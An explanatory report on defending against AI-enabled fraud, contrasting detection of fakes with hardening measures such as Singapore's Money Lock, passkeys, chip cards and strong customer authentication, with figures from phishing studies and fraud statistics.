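# Removing attack surfaces versus detecting attacks: two defences against AI-enabled threats

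## Two ways to defend against deception by AI

Deception by AI means using AI to make something false pass as genuine, such as an email in a colleague's style, a relative's voice on the telephone, or a photograph of an event that never took place. Generative models produce such material cheaply and in large quantities, and they also lower the cost of attacking software and designing biological sequences. Apart from preparing to recover afterwards, which research on resilience covers, defenders have two broad responses. They can try to recognise a fake when it arrives, or they can redesign the system so that the attacker gains nothing even when people believe the fake.

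A clerk in a finance department answers a video call from someone who looks and sounds like the chief executive. The caller wants an urgent wire transfer for a confidential acquisition and says the board would like to skip the normal approval. When the clerk proposes checking with the chief financial officer, the caller replies that there is no time. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, based this scene on reported frauds that used deepfakes, which are AI-made images, videos or voices that pass for a real person or event. If the clerk alone can send the money, the company's defence is one person's judgement of a face, a voice and a story, perhaps helped by software that scores the video for signs of synthesis.

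Since November 2023, banks in Singapore have let customers lock part of an account's balance with a feature named Money Lock. According to *Money Lock feature*, a guide from the government's financial education programme, MoneySense, nobody can transfer the locked money out digitally, and some banks require the customer to visit a branch or cash machine to unlock it. A caller with a perfect copy of the customer's voice, or even the customer's login details, cannot move that money remotely. The caller would instead have to persuade the customer to make the trip, which takes longer.

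### Attack surface, hardening, detection and arms race

In its glossary, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a system's *attack surface* as the points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The people who run the system should count too, such as a clerk who can release money or help desk staff who can reset a password.

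Hardening has a broad and a narrow sense. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a catalogue of cyber defences. Its *Harden* category lists 55 techniques that make systems harder to break into, and that defenders generally put in place before a system goes live. OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, also favours a broad definition in its glossary, but quotes a stricter one from NIST, under which hardening serves to "eliminate a means of attack". The difference matters once AI improves the attacker's performance, because MITRE's list includes passwords and one-time codes, which a convincing caller can talk people into reading out. In the strict sense, hardening means changing a system so that a kind of attack fails however well the attacker carries it out. One example is passkeys, which are login credentials that work only with the genuine site.

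Detection means judging whether a message, person, file or order is hostile or fake, and acting on the judgement. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, taught students of computer security a design rule from 1965, called fail-safe defaults, that shows how far the two approaches differ. The rule is to refuse access unless some condition permits it (a permission rule), rather than to grant access unless some condition forbids it (an exclusion rule). A faulty permission rule tends to shut out a legitimate user, who complains, whereas a faulty exclusion rule lets an intruder in, and nobody may notice. A detector is an exclusion rule, because it lets through whatever it fails to flag.

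Detection also tends to start an arms race, in which each side adapts to the other's improvements. Some deepfake detectors relied on faults in the blinking and gaze of synthetic faces, but Ho and colleagues note that high-resolution generators can now imitate those signals. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021) describes a trade-off between accuracy and robustness in detectors that learn from data. Attackers can manipulate the patterns these detectors depend on, and training the detectors to resist manipulation often makes them less accurate, because it steers them away from patterns that also help to catch new attacks. The arms race also burdens defenders more than attackers. In the speech *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity* (2025), Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, pointed out that fraudsters can approach many victims, need only a few successes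 and lose little when an attempt fails. A bank has to review and test each defence before using it, and one miss can be very expensive.

### Defences that mix the two

Many defences combine hardening with detection. Where a defence falls between the two depends on how much of it would still work if the attacker's deception were perfect. Money Lock would still work in full, whereas software that looks for traces of synthesis in a video would not work at all.

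Procedural rules are near the hardening end of the range. Ho and colleagues recommend callbacks, confirmation through a second channel and dual authorisation for high-value actions. The reasoning, which Levchenko's slides present as separation of privilege, is that no single deception is enough when two people hold separate keys. This works only if the rule has no exceptions. The fake chief executive asks for an exception, and a clerk who can grant one must again judge whether the caller is genuine.

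Customer checks, in which a bank or supplier establishes who is asking before serving them, fall somewhere between the two defences. Requiring a check restricts access, but the check itself often relies on detection. Barr noted that banks' identity checks often use voice detection, which AI tools may be able to fool. A bank can also examine the account receiving a payment, and a flawless imitation of the sender does not make that account look less suspicious.

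Provenance, a verifiable record of where a piece of media came from and how it changed, also combines the two defences. Making a fake more realistic does not make its digital signature valid. However, *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a valid record can establish a file's chain of custody without showing that the event in the picture happened. Re-encoding the file or capturing the screen can also remove the record. People then have to judge the unsigned file for themselves unless a rule requires them to reject all unsigned files, which is practical only where nearly all genuine files are signed. Watermarks, hidden signals that a generator places in its output so that it can be recognised later, are closer to detection, since a missing watermark proves nothing about a file.

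Even a perfect detector would not stop every fraud. Ho and colleagues observe that a correct warning does not prevent fraud if it arrives after the transfer or if the clerk ignores it.

### The arithmetic of alarms

How much a detector's alarm is worth depends on how rare the fakes are. Let s be the detection rate, the share of fakes that the detector flags. Let f be the false alarm rate, the share of genuine items that it flags by mistake, and let p be the base rate, the share of all items that are in fact fake. The share of alarms that are right is then

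sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

The top of the fraction counts the fakes that set off an alarm, and the bottom counts all the alarms. Suppose a bank receives one million calls, of which 100 are fake, and its detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. It raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones (1% of the 999,900 genuine calls), so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is for a fake call. The table varies one figure at a time, still for a million calls.

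| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Fake calls | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 95% | 1% | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |

Catching every fake barely raises the share of alarms that are correct. Cutting false alarms a hundredfold raises it a great deal, and so does a hundredfold rise in the number of fakes. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson reached the same conclusion about software that monitors computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson assumed a million log records a day, 20 of which came from intrusions. With perfect detection, two-thirds of alarms would be correct at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, but only about 2% would be at one in 1,000. Axelsson also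 cited studies of operators in power stations and factories, which suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm system well before half its alarms are false.

Benchmark scores can hide the problem because the usual summary score for a detector, the area under the curve that plots its detection rate against its false alarm rate, does not depend on the base rate. In a worked example by Ho and colleagues, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and disturbs 1% of legitimate calls is right in 47.6% of its interventions when one call in a hundred is an attack, but in 0.9% when one in ten thousand is. Its score is the same in both cases. Combining several detectors does not necessarily help. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), an ensemble of image detectors had a false alarm rate 9.4 times as high as that of a single detector. If 1% of images were synthetic, about 13% of the ensemble's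 alarms would be right, compared with about 57% of the single detector's.

Detection can still be useful, because some false alarms do less harm than others. In the bank's case, each fraud caught comes with about 105 false alarms. That is intolerable if each alarm blocks a customer's account, but may be well worthwhile if it only prompts a two-minute callback before a large transfer. Ho and colleagues add that a defender can raise the base rate by checking only high-value decisions, where attacks are likely to make up a larger share.

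### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again, and AI makes each new attempt cheaper. Suppose each try has a 5% chance of getting past a defence, independently of the others. The chance that 20 tries all fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. With 100 tries, that chance rises above 99%.

Adding layers of defence makes repeated attacks less likely to succeed. If the layers fail independently, an attack's chance of passing all of them is the product of their miss rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states this independence assumption explicitly. Two layers that each miss 5% of attacks together miss 0.25%, which lowers the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds from 64% with one layer to about 5%. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) showed that a few extra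 layers can offset an exponential increase in the number of independent attacks.

Real attempts are often not independent, so assuming independence can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chances. Repeating an identical trick gains an attacker little, since a defence that stops it once will typically stop it every time. Lohn models an attacker who learns, and who can keep using a way past a layer after finding it. Against the two 5% layers, this attacker needs about 40 tries on average, compared with about 400 if each try were independent. Layers can also share a weakness, and Jia and colleagues warn that two apparently independent signals in an image may fail together once someone regenerates the image with AI.

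Each attempt also risks discovery. If that risk is 5% per try, the chance of staying hidden through 20 tries is the same 36%. In one of Lohn's examples, 100,000 attackers who learn face 15 layers, each of which takes about 20 tries to break, and the defender notices 5% of attempts. The chance of even one breach is below 5%. This assumes that the defender removes each discovered attacker and repairs the broken layers. Discovery is a much smaller setback for a fraudster who can hang up and dial the next number.

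### What hardening needs in return

If a safeguard does not depend on whether someone seems genuine, an attacker cannot get past it by seeming genuine, even after a million tries. Defenders cannot always build such a safeguard, because someone has to define a condition for release that a machine or fixed procedure can check without judging appearances. Banks can define such conditions for a payment. A viewer deciding whether to believe a video of a politician has no such safeguard, because believing the video involves no transaction that could be held until a condition is met.

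People also have to use the gate. By January 2024, two months after its launch, about 38,000 account holders had put S$3.2 billion under Money Lock, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore's 'Money Lock' Safeguards S$3.2 Billion Across 38,000 Bank Accounts* (2024). By mid-2025, almost 400,000 customers had locked up S$30 billion, according to unnamed reports cited in a reader's letter to the Malaysian newspaper The Star, *Locking money safely away from the scammers* (2026). In both cases the average was roughly S$80,000 per customer. These figures do not show how much fraud the lock prevented, since thieves would never have reached most of that money anyway. Inconvenience limits adoption, and Barr suspected that the customers whom criminals most want to target may be the ones who most dislike inconvenience.

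Finally, the gate needs a secure recovery route for customers who lose a card, forget a code or want their money. If a bank released locked savings after a call to its help line, an attacker could call with a cloned voice, and the bank would again depend on a clerk to detect the fake. *As scams rise in Singapore, Trust Bank makes it harder to transfer money out* (Siew, 2025) describes a stricter route at one digital bank. The customer logs in to the app, taps a physical card on the phone and enters a six-digit key, then waits 12 hours before withdrawing anything. A remote thief lacks the card, and the wait gives a customer under a caller's influence time to reconsider. The same delay applies to customers in an emergency, which is one reason MoneySense advises people to consider carefully how much they lock.

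### Four questions for any defence

The same four questions apply to a lock and to a detector:

- **What was protected?** Money Lock covers the sum that the customer has locked and leaves the rest of the account as exposed as before.
- **How did attackers adapt?** They may improve the fake, look for a weak recovery route, or persuade the legitimate user to open the gate for them.
- **What was measured?** Adoption, accuracy on a benchmark and money lost to fraud are different quantities, and a defence can do well on the first two without reducing the third.
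- **Where did the attacks go?** Criminologists use the word displacement for the move to another target or method after one has closed, and a bank whose own losses fall may only have sent the thieves to a competitor's customers.

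## Phishing and passkeys

Phishing means tricking people into giving up login details or access by posing as someone they trust. A typical attack uses a message that seems to come from a bank, an employer or a colleague, and a copy of a real login page. The victim types a password into the copy, and the attacker uses it on the real site. Many services also ask for a one-time code from a text message or an app. Someone who believes the page is real will often type in the code too, and the attacker can use it before it expires.

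Defenders try to detect phishing by filtering email and training people to notice fakes. They have also hardened logins with passkeys, which leave the victim with no secret to type.

### How a passkey login works

A passkey is a pair of linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The private key can produce a digital signature, a piece of data that nobody without the key could have made for a given message. The public key lets anyone check a signature but does not help them forge one. When a user sets up a passkey, a phone, computer or plug-in security key creates a new pair for that site alone, stores the private key with the site's web address, and sends the public key to the site.

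Each login then takes five steps:

1. The site sends the browser a challenge, which is a long random number that it has not used before.
2. The browser notes the address of the page that is asking, and passes the challenge and the address to the device that holds the passkeys.
3. The device looks for a passkey stored under that address. The user approves the login with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, which the device checks without sending it anywhere.
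4. The device signs a message that contains the challenge and the address.
5. The site checks the signature with the public key.

In symbols, if c is the challenge and a is the address that the browser noted, the device sends the signature

s = Sign(private key, (c, a)).

The site lets the user in only if the signature s passes the check against the public key, the challenge c is the one the site just issued, and the address a is the site's own.

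Suppose an attacker builds a flawless copy of a bank's login page at a slightly different address, and the user is completely fooled. The device has no passkey for the copy's address, so it has nothing to sign with. The copy cannot substitute the bank's address, because the browser supplies the address. If the attacker obtained a signature made for the copy's address, the bank would reject it for having the wrong address. A signature recorded during an earlier login would fail because its challenge would be out of date. Even a thief who stole the bank's whole database would get only public keys, which cannot be used to sign.

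However convincing the fake is, the attacker therefore gets nothing to reuse when the user clicks the link and tries to log in. But passkeys protect only the login. The link can still lead to malicious software, and a customer who has logged in properly can still approve a payment to a fraudster.

### How much better is AI at phishing?

According to a widely repeated statistic, 54% of people click on phishing emails written by AI, compared with 12% for ordinary ones. Microsoft (2025) included it in its annual *Digital Defense Report* as a 4.5-fold increase. The figures come from a single experiment with 101 people, which Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) ran in and around universities and reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*.

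The researchers recruited participants with flyers and university mailing lists, offered them $5, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They then assigned people at random to four groups of about 25:

- The control group received a spam email from the researchers' own inboxes. Email programs kept blocking it, so the team toned it down until it got through.
- The second group received one email that human experts had written to appeal to students and researchers in general.
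- For the third group, an AI tool searched the web for information about each person and wrote an individual email.
- The fourth group received emails from the same tool, after a person had checked and sometimes edited them.

The click rates were 12%, 54%, 54% and 56%. In groups of this size, 12% is about three people and 54% is 13 or 14. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 3% to 31% for the control email and 33% to 73% for the AI emails. The gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. The experiment counted clicks and did not test whether anyone would have typed a password.

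The experiment's choice of comparison matters more than its sample. The 12% figure is for a reworked spam email, and the human experts matched the AI, so the experiment mostly measured the advantage of a well-targeted email over a poorly targeted one. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) treated that advantage as established. Its own user study asked people how suspicious they found AI-written emails, because sending such emails to real targets raises ethical problems. Those problems also help explain why people have relied so heavily on one small experiment.

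AI changes the cost of phishing far more than the click rate. Heiding and colleagues spent about 34 minutes per target when they researched four people and wrote to them by hand. The automated tool needed no human time and cost about four cents per email. They estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when attackers have many targets. An employee who once might have received one tailored phishing email a year could now receive one every week.

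### Teaching people to spot the fakes

Many employers try to prepare staff by sending them simulated phishing emails. Anyone who clicks lands on a page that explains the mistake, a method known as embedded training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of this method at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The trial covered more than 19,500 employees over eight months in 2023 and used ten different simulated emails.

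The hospital system randomly divided its staff into five groups of nearly 4,000. In four groups, people who clicked saw training, either a static page or an interactive exercise, with either general advice or advice about the email they had just fallen for. In the control group, they saw only an error message. On average, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. This difference was statistically significant but much smaller than the differences between emails. About 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to vacation policy. Training had no visible effect on the click rate for the vacation email, which was 31.0% in the control group and between 29.9% and 32.0% in the trained groups.

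Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once, up from 9.7% after the first month. Avoiding one email was a weak predictor of avoiding the next. Employees also had to take a separate annual security course, and Ho, Mirian and colleagues found no significant link between how recently people had taken it and how often they clicked.

The effect was weak partly because few people took in the training. More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of visitors completed the training. People who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

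In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which parts of embedded training work by sending three simulated phishing emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a partner company. People improved after failing a test, but a short warning about the consequences of failing again worked as well as the training material, so the benefit seemed to come from being reminded that phishing exists. Rewards for reporting suspicious emails did not help, nor did compulsory training for the people who clicked most. The researchers concluded that people fail mainly from a lack of attention, and that more knowledge does not help with this.

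*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence over a longer period, from 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. Of the people who had clicked on one email, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who had not. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people, such as their role or computer skills. After adjusting for these differences, clicking and seeing the training page raised the estimated chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Pages that urged people to report suspicious emails could largely remove this effect. Unlike the San Diego trial, this study had no randomly chosen control group, so the estimate depends on the statistical model.

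Even a real improvement of 1.7 points would do little against an attacker who needs only one victim. If an attacker writes to 50 employees who each have an independent 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 99.5%. Training that lowers each person's chance to 8.3% reduces this to 98.7%.

These simulations contained little or no AI-written text, so if anything they probably overstate the benefits of training. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, participants found the writing and layout of the AI emails as trustworthy as those of the human experts' emails. The sender most often made them suspicious, because the researchers had to use an address of their own. Passkeys automate a similar check, on the address of the login page, at every login.

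Simulated campaigns still have one clear use, teaching people to report suspicious emails. A prompt report lets a security team warn everyone else. In the university's data, 43% of people who had reported one simulated email also reported the next, compared with 4% of those who had not.

### Google's study of login challenges

Before passkeys, companies had begun to add checks to the password. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) measured how well these worked at Google, which employed most of the researchers. When a login looked suspicious, Google asked for further proof, such as a code or a tap on a registered phone. The study looked back at more than 350,000 attempts to hijack accounts in early 2018, divided into automated bots that tried stolen or guessed passwords (300,000), phishing (about 51,000) and targeted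 attacks on particular people (453). The table gives the share of challenges that attackers failed or abandoned, with the margin of error where it exceeds ten points.

| Challenge | Bots | Phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key | 100% (±25) | 100% (±28) | 2 out of 2 |
| Prompt on a registered phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Code from an authenticator app | 100% | 94% | too few cases |
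| Code sent to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | too few cases |
| Security question | too few cases | 93% | too few cases |
| Naming the backup email address | 73% | 68% | 79% (±26) |
| Naming the phone number on file | 100% (±16) | 26% | 50% (±20) |
| Naming the place of the last login | 100% (±28) | 10% | too few cases |

Almost any challenge stopped the bots. Phishers did much better against questions about facts, because they could ask the victim for the answer on their fake page. Security questions seem to be an exception, because victims often could not remember their own answers, and 78% of the answers that phishers supplied were wrong.

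The prompt on the phone showed the type and location of the device trying to log in, whereas a text message with a code contains no information about who is trying to log in. Doerfler and colleagues suggested that this is why phishers passed 4% of text-message challenges but only 1% of prompts. The user still had to notice that something was wrong, and the prompt failed against targeted attackers one time in ten. A security key doesn't depend on the user noticing because, like a passkey, it checks the site's address itself.

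The perfect score for security keys is based on very few cases. Error margins of 25 and 28 points suggest about a dozen challenges each for bots and phishing, and there were only two targeted attacks. The case for keys and passkeys therefore relies more on how they work than on this count. The comparison between challenges was also not randomised. Google chose the strongest challenge available for each account, and people who had registered a phone may have been more careful in other ways.

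The figures for codes reflect attacks in 2018, when phishers could already relay codes but most did not manage it. Microsoft reported in 2025 that attacks in which the attacker sits between the victim and the real site and relays the whole login had become increasingly common against universities and research bodies. It would therefore be risky to assume that text-message codes still have a 96% success rate.

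### Evidence since 2019

In August 2022 Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, reported that at least 76 of its employees had received text messages leading to a fake login page. Three of them entered their passwords, but the attackers still could not log in because Cloudflare required every employee to use a physical security key. Twilio, a communications company without that protection, suffered a very similar attack at about the same time, and the intruders reached customer data. This comparison is not a controlled trial, but it shows that security keys can block an attack even after employees have been deceived.

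Broader figures are harder to interpret. According to Microsoft, multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof besides the password, blocks more than 99% of unauthorised access attempts. The figure does not separate passkeys from codes, or mass password guessing from skilled deception. Since even text-message codes stopped all the bots in Google's sample, a high overall rate is weak evidence of protection against targeted attacks. In a survey by the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body that develops the passkey standard, 32% of organisations that had deployed passkeys reported fewer phishing-related incidents. The survey recorded managers' impressions, the Alliance has an interest in the result, and most respondents did not report this benefit.

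### Adoption in 2026

The FIDO Alliance estimated in May 2026 that 5 billion passkeys were in use worldwide, based on public data and its own records. In its survey of 11,000 consumers in ten countries, 75% had set up at least one passkey, but only 49% used them regularly when they could.

Estimates of workplace adoption vary with the question asked. The same survey found that 68% of organisations had deployed passkeys for staff logins or were doing so, a figure that includes pilot projects, according to the FIDO Alliance's summary. Separately, the FIDO Alliance and the access-control company HID surveyed 500 managers in five countries and found that 93% of organisations had started on passkeys in some way but only 13% had deployed them at scale. Biometric Update's *Passkey adoption stalls at scale despite strong interest, new study shows* reported the result in June 2026.

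Passkeys also give less protection than their number suggests, because most services that offer them still accept passwords. In the larger survey, 57% of organisations relied mainly on login methods open to phishing for their staff's daily work, and only 28% had stopped using passwords altogether.

### Where the attacks went

**Fallback methods.** If an account accepts either a passkey or a password with a text-message code, an attacker can ignore the passkey and try to steal the code. Microsoft (2026) wrote in May that an account is only as secure as its weakest credential. Adding a passkey makes logging in more convenient, but the attack surface stays the same until someone removes the old method. In 2018, Google's system dealt with a version of this problem by refusing to offer a weaker challenge to anyone who had failed a stronger one. This locked out some legitimate users until they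 could return to a familiar device or network.

Passkeys need a recovery route, but it is hard to make one both safe and usable. In Google's data, 55% of people trying to recover an account completed a prompt on their phone, 42% entered a code from a text message and only 7% managed to use a printed backup code. While 61% could give the phone number on file, asking for that number at login had stopped only 26% of phishing attempts. Help desks that restore access by telephone are also vulnerable to callers using cloned voices.

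**Enrolment.** A passkey does not protect an account until someone has registered it. In 2026 attackers began using the switch to passkeys as a cover story. From May, Entra, Microsoft's login service for organisations, could remind staff to register a passkey, in some cases by default. Forrester's *Microsoft Makes Passkeys Default* gives 1 September as the date passkeys became the standard way to log in to Entra. Employees therefore had good reason to expect a message about setting one up. Okta's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* describes callers who used this expectation to abuse the registration process, though Okta, an identity company, had not itself seen them compromise any Microsoft accounts.

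By September the evidence was firmer. *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues, 2026) described intrusions, investigated by Microsoft, in which attackers called or texted people and pretended to help them set up passkeys. The attackers got into accounts, added their own login methods so that they could return, and read email and stored files. In fewer cases, they used a captured account to send the same request to the victim's colleagues. Microsoft noted that an employee's memory of a call or text was often the earliest evidence of how a break-in had started, and sometimes the only evidence.

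None of these attacks breaks the cryptography. Once an attacker has registered a login method, the system treats them as the account's owner, and changing the victim's password may not shut them out. Hardening the login moved the human judgement to an earlier step, when an employee has to decide whether a request to set up a passkey is genuine. An organisation can harden that step too, for example by requiring staff to register in person or to confirm a new passkey with an existing one.

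**Stolen sessions.** After a login, a site gives the browser a token, a piece of data that keeps the user logged in from page to page. A thief who copies the token can often use the account without logging in, no matter how strong the login was. Microsoft described a rapid rise in infostealers, malicious programs that collect passwords and tokens for sale to other criminals. Sites can limit the damage by making tokens expire sooner or by tying each one to a single device.

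Microsoft also reported more attacks that persuade people to approve a login that the attacker has started on another device. Of the cases it observed in the year to mid-2025, 93% came in the second half of that period. Checking the page's address does not help, since the victim approves the request on a genuine page. Among the initial break-ins that one of Microsoft's security teams reported, 47% relied on tricking users into running a harmful command themselves and 35% on phishing. Other attackers have turned to the accounts that programs use to communicate with one another, which often have wide powers and weak protection.

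Microsoft explicitly linked attackers' shift to program accounts with stronger logins for people. The other shifts are harder to attribute to passkeys. Few organisations had deployed passkeys at scale even in 2026, so many attackers had not yet been forced to change methods. Some of the other methods also get around email filters, which may be another reason attackers use them. The evidence shows that attackers use other routes, but not how much of the phishing that passkeys prevented other attacks have replaced.

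### What NIST requires

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, updated in 2025 as SP 800-63-4, apply to US federal agencies, and many other organisations follow them by choice. They define phishing resistance as protection that does not depend on the user's vigilance, which matches the strict sense of hardening. Any method in which a person types in a code does not meet this definition, because nothing ties the code to the genuine site.

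The guidelines set three levels of assurance for logins:

- **Level 1** allows a single method, including a password on its own, which must then have at least 15 characters.
- **Level 2** requires two different kinds of proof, such as a device and a PIN. The service must offer at least one phishing-resistant option. Federal agencies must go further and require their own staff, contractors and partners to use one.
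- **Level 3** requires a phishing-resistant method with a private key that cannot leave its device.

Many people's passkeys sync between devices through an account with a company such as Apple or Google, so losing a phone does not mean losing the passkeys. These passkeys can meet NIST's level 2 but not level 3, because the private key can be copied and its safety depends partly on that account. NIST also restricts codes sent by text message or phone call, requiring services that use them to offer an alternative and warn users of the risk. It does not accept security questions or emailed codes as login methods.

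The level 2 rule leaves the choice to the customer. A service can comply by offering passkeys even if most of its customers keep using passwords and codes, which leaves their accounts as easy to phish as before.

NIST's rules also cover the routes attackers used in 2026. A service must notify the account holder when someone adds a new login method or recovers the account. But the notice arrives after the change, and a victim who believes the caller was helping to set up a passkey will be expecting it.

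## Chip cards, bank transfers and scams that persuade the payer

A customer who logs in with a passkey can still send money to a fraudster. Banks met this problem early because they hardened payments well before logins. Chips made payment cards very hard to copy, and European law later required stronger proof of identity for online payments. Criminals then found it harder to pose as customers, and a growing share of losses now comes from customers they have persuaded to pay.

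### Stripes and chips

The magnetic stripe on a payment card stores the card number, the expiry date and a short check value, which stay the same for every purchase. A criminal who reads the stripe can therefore write the same data to a blank card, and the bank will receive identical information from the copy and the original.

A chip contains a secret key, k, which the chip never reveals and which the bank that issued the card can also work out. At each purchase the terminal sends the chip the amount, the date and a random number. The chip adds a counter, which goes up with every transaction, and calculates

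code = MAC(k, amount, date, random number, counter).

A message authentication code (MAC) is a function whose output nobody can predict without the key. The bank repeats the calculation and approves the payment only if its result matches the card's. A criminal who records the exchange can't reuse the code, because it is tied to a purchase that has already happened. Passkeys use a random challenge to prevent the same kind of reuse.

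The chip proves that the genuine card is present but not who is holding it, so banks also ask for a PIN.

Criminals still copy cards because most chip cards also carry a magnetic stripe. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, describes criminals who copy stripes at cash machines and ticket machines and typically use the fake cards in countries that have not yet moved to chips. Like a password kept alongside a passkey, the stripe remains useful to thieves as long as some terminals accept it.

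### Who pays for a copied card

Shops had little reason to buy chip terminals while the banks that issued the cards bore most of the losses from counterfeits. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard changed this with a liability shift, in Britain from January 2005 and in the United States from October 2015. Shops could keep terminals that read only stripes, but if a criminal used a counterfeit of a chip card at one, the loss now fell on the shop's side of the transaction. If the shop had a chip terminal but the bank had issued a card without a chip, the bank still paid.

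UK Finance says counterfeit fraud on British cards has fallen since 2008, and credits the adoption of chip cards in Britain and later abroad. The table gives its figures for the last decade. "Remote purchases" means fraud with stolen card details online, by phone or by post.

| Type of card fraud | Losses 2016 | Losses 2025 | Cases 2016 | Cases 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | £36.9m | £4.7m | 108,597 | 18,477 |
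| Remote purchases | £432.3m | £423.5m | 1,437,832 | 3,196,962 |
| Lost and stolen cards | £96.3m | £109.8m | 231,164 | 449,189 |

Counterfeit losses fell by 87%, mostly between 2016 and 2019, when many American shops were installing chip terminals. The timing is consistent with UK Finance's explanation but doesn't prove it.

A chip doesn't protect a remote purchase, because no terminal reads the card. Remote fraud already made up 70% of card losses in 2016, so any shift in fraud from shops to the internet had probably mostly happened by then. Over the next nine years, losses from remote fraud barely changed, while the number of cases more than doubled. People also spent more on cards, and total card fraud fell from about 8.4p to 5.7p per £100 spent.

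Some thieves now steal the real card by distracting its owner or trapping the card in a cash machine, and they watch or film the owner entering the PIN. Contactless payments, which usually need no PIN, accounted for £46.8 million of fraud in 2025.

### Strong customer authentication

The European Union made online payments more secure with a rule called strong customer authentication, which took effect in 2020. The customer must supply at least two of three kinds of proof: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; or something they are, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the resulting authentication code must also be specific to the amount and payee, so nobody can reuse it for another payment. Small or low-risk payments can be exempt.

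The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) and the European Central Bank found that card payments in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, were generally less prone to fraud with strong authentication than without it. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the law does not require strong authentication. Distant sellers may attract more fraud for other reasons, so the lack of a requirement may not account for the whole gap.

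Total losses nevertheless rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024. Card losses grew by 29% to €1.3 billion, and losses on credit transfers (payments from one bank account to another) grew by 16% to €2.2 billion. The EBA described the fraud rate as stable at around 0.002% of the value of all payments, but a rise of a fifth could be invisible in a figure rounded that far. The EBA also warned of newer frauds that target exempt payments or manipulate genuine users into authenticating fraudulent payments.

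The benefit of strong authentication was less clear for credit transfers. According to Payment Expert (2025), a trade publication, the joint study found that authenticated transfers can have higher fraud rates than others. This is probably because banks apply the check more consistently to large or risky payments, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether the check works.

British figures show a similar limit for codes sent to a phone. UK Finance reports that criminals persuade customers to reveal one-time codes, then use them to make a purchase or to add the card to a digital wallet on their own device. The average loss per remote purchase case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, which UK Finance attributes partly to stronger authentication, but thieves attacked more cards.

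### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication establishes who is asking for a payment, and authorisation is the account holder's decision to allow it. In unauthorised fraud, a criminal makes the payment without the account holder's consent. In authorised payment fraud, which British sources call authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the criminal deceives the account holder into making it.

Suppose a customer sees an advertisement for an investment and sends £10,000 to the company behind it. The banking app checks the customer's fingerprint, recognises the phone and shows the correct amount and payee. These checks all work as intended. The customer is mistaken only about what the company will do with the money, and a fingerprint or code provides no evidence about that. Stronger authentication would make the bank more certain of the customer's identity, but it would not correct the customer's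 mistake.

The distinction also affects who bears the loss. British customers get a full refund in more than 98% of unauthorised cases, according to UK Finance (2025). In the EEA, users bore about 85% of losses on credit transfers in 2024. The EBA attributed this mainly to scams that tricked users into starting the payment.

### The British figures

Unauthorised fraud cost £703.4 million in Britain in 2025, down 5%, and authorised payment fraud cost £576.4 million, up 19%. Authorised fraud made up 45% of the total, compared with 35% in 2020. The percentage changes use UK Finance's 2024 figures, which it has revised upward to £744.2 million and £484.0 million. Comparing 2025 with the 2024 totals first published would overstate the growth of authorised fraud.

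The trend continued in the first half of 2026, when authorised losses rose 22% from a year earlier to £316 million and unauthorised losses fell 2% to £343.5 million (Business Quarter, *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m*, 2026).

UK Finance divides authorised fraud by whether the money reaches the person the payer meant to pay. In *malicious redirection*, a criminal diverts a payment intended for someone legitimate, such as a solicitor. In *malicious payee* fraud, the money reaches the intended recipient, who is a fraudster.

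| Scam | Group | Losses 2020 | Losses 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice with changed bank details | Redirection | £68.8m | £41.3m |
| Fake chief executive | Redirection | £4.8m | £5.6m |
| Fake bank staff or police | Redirection | £90.9m | £55.5m |
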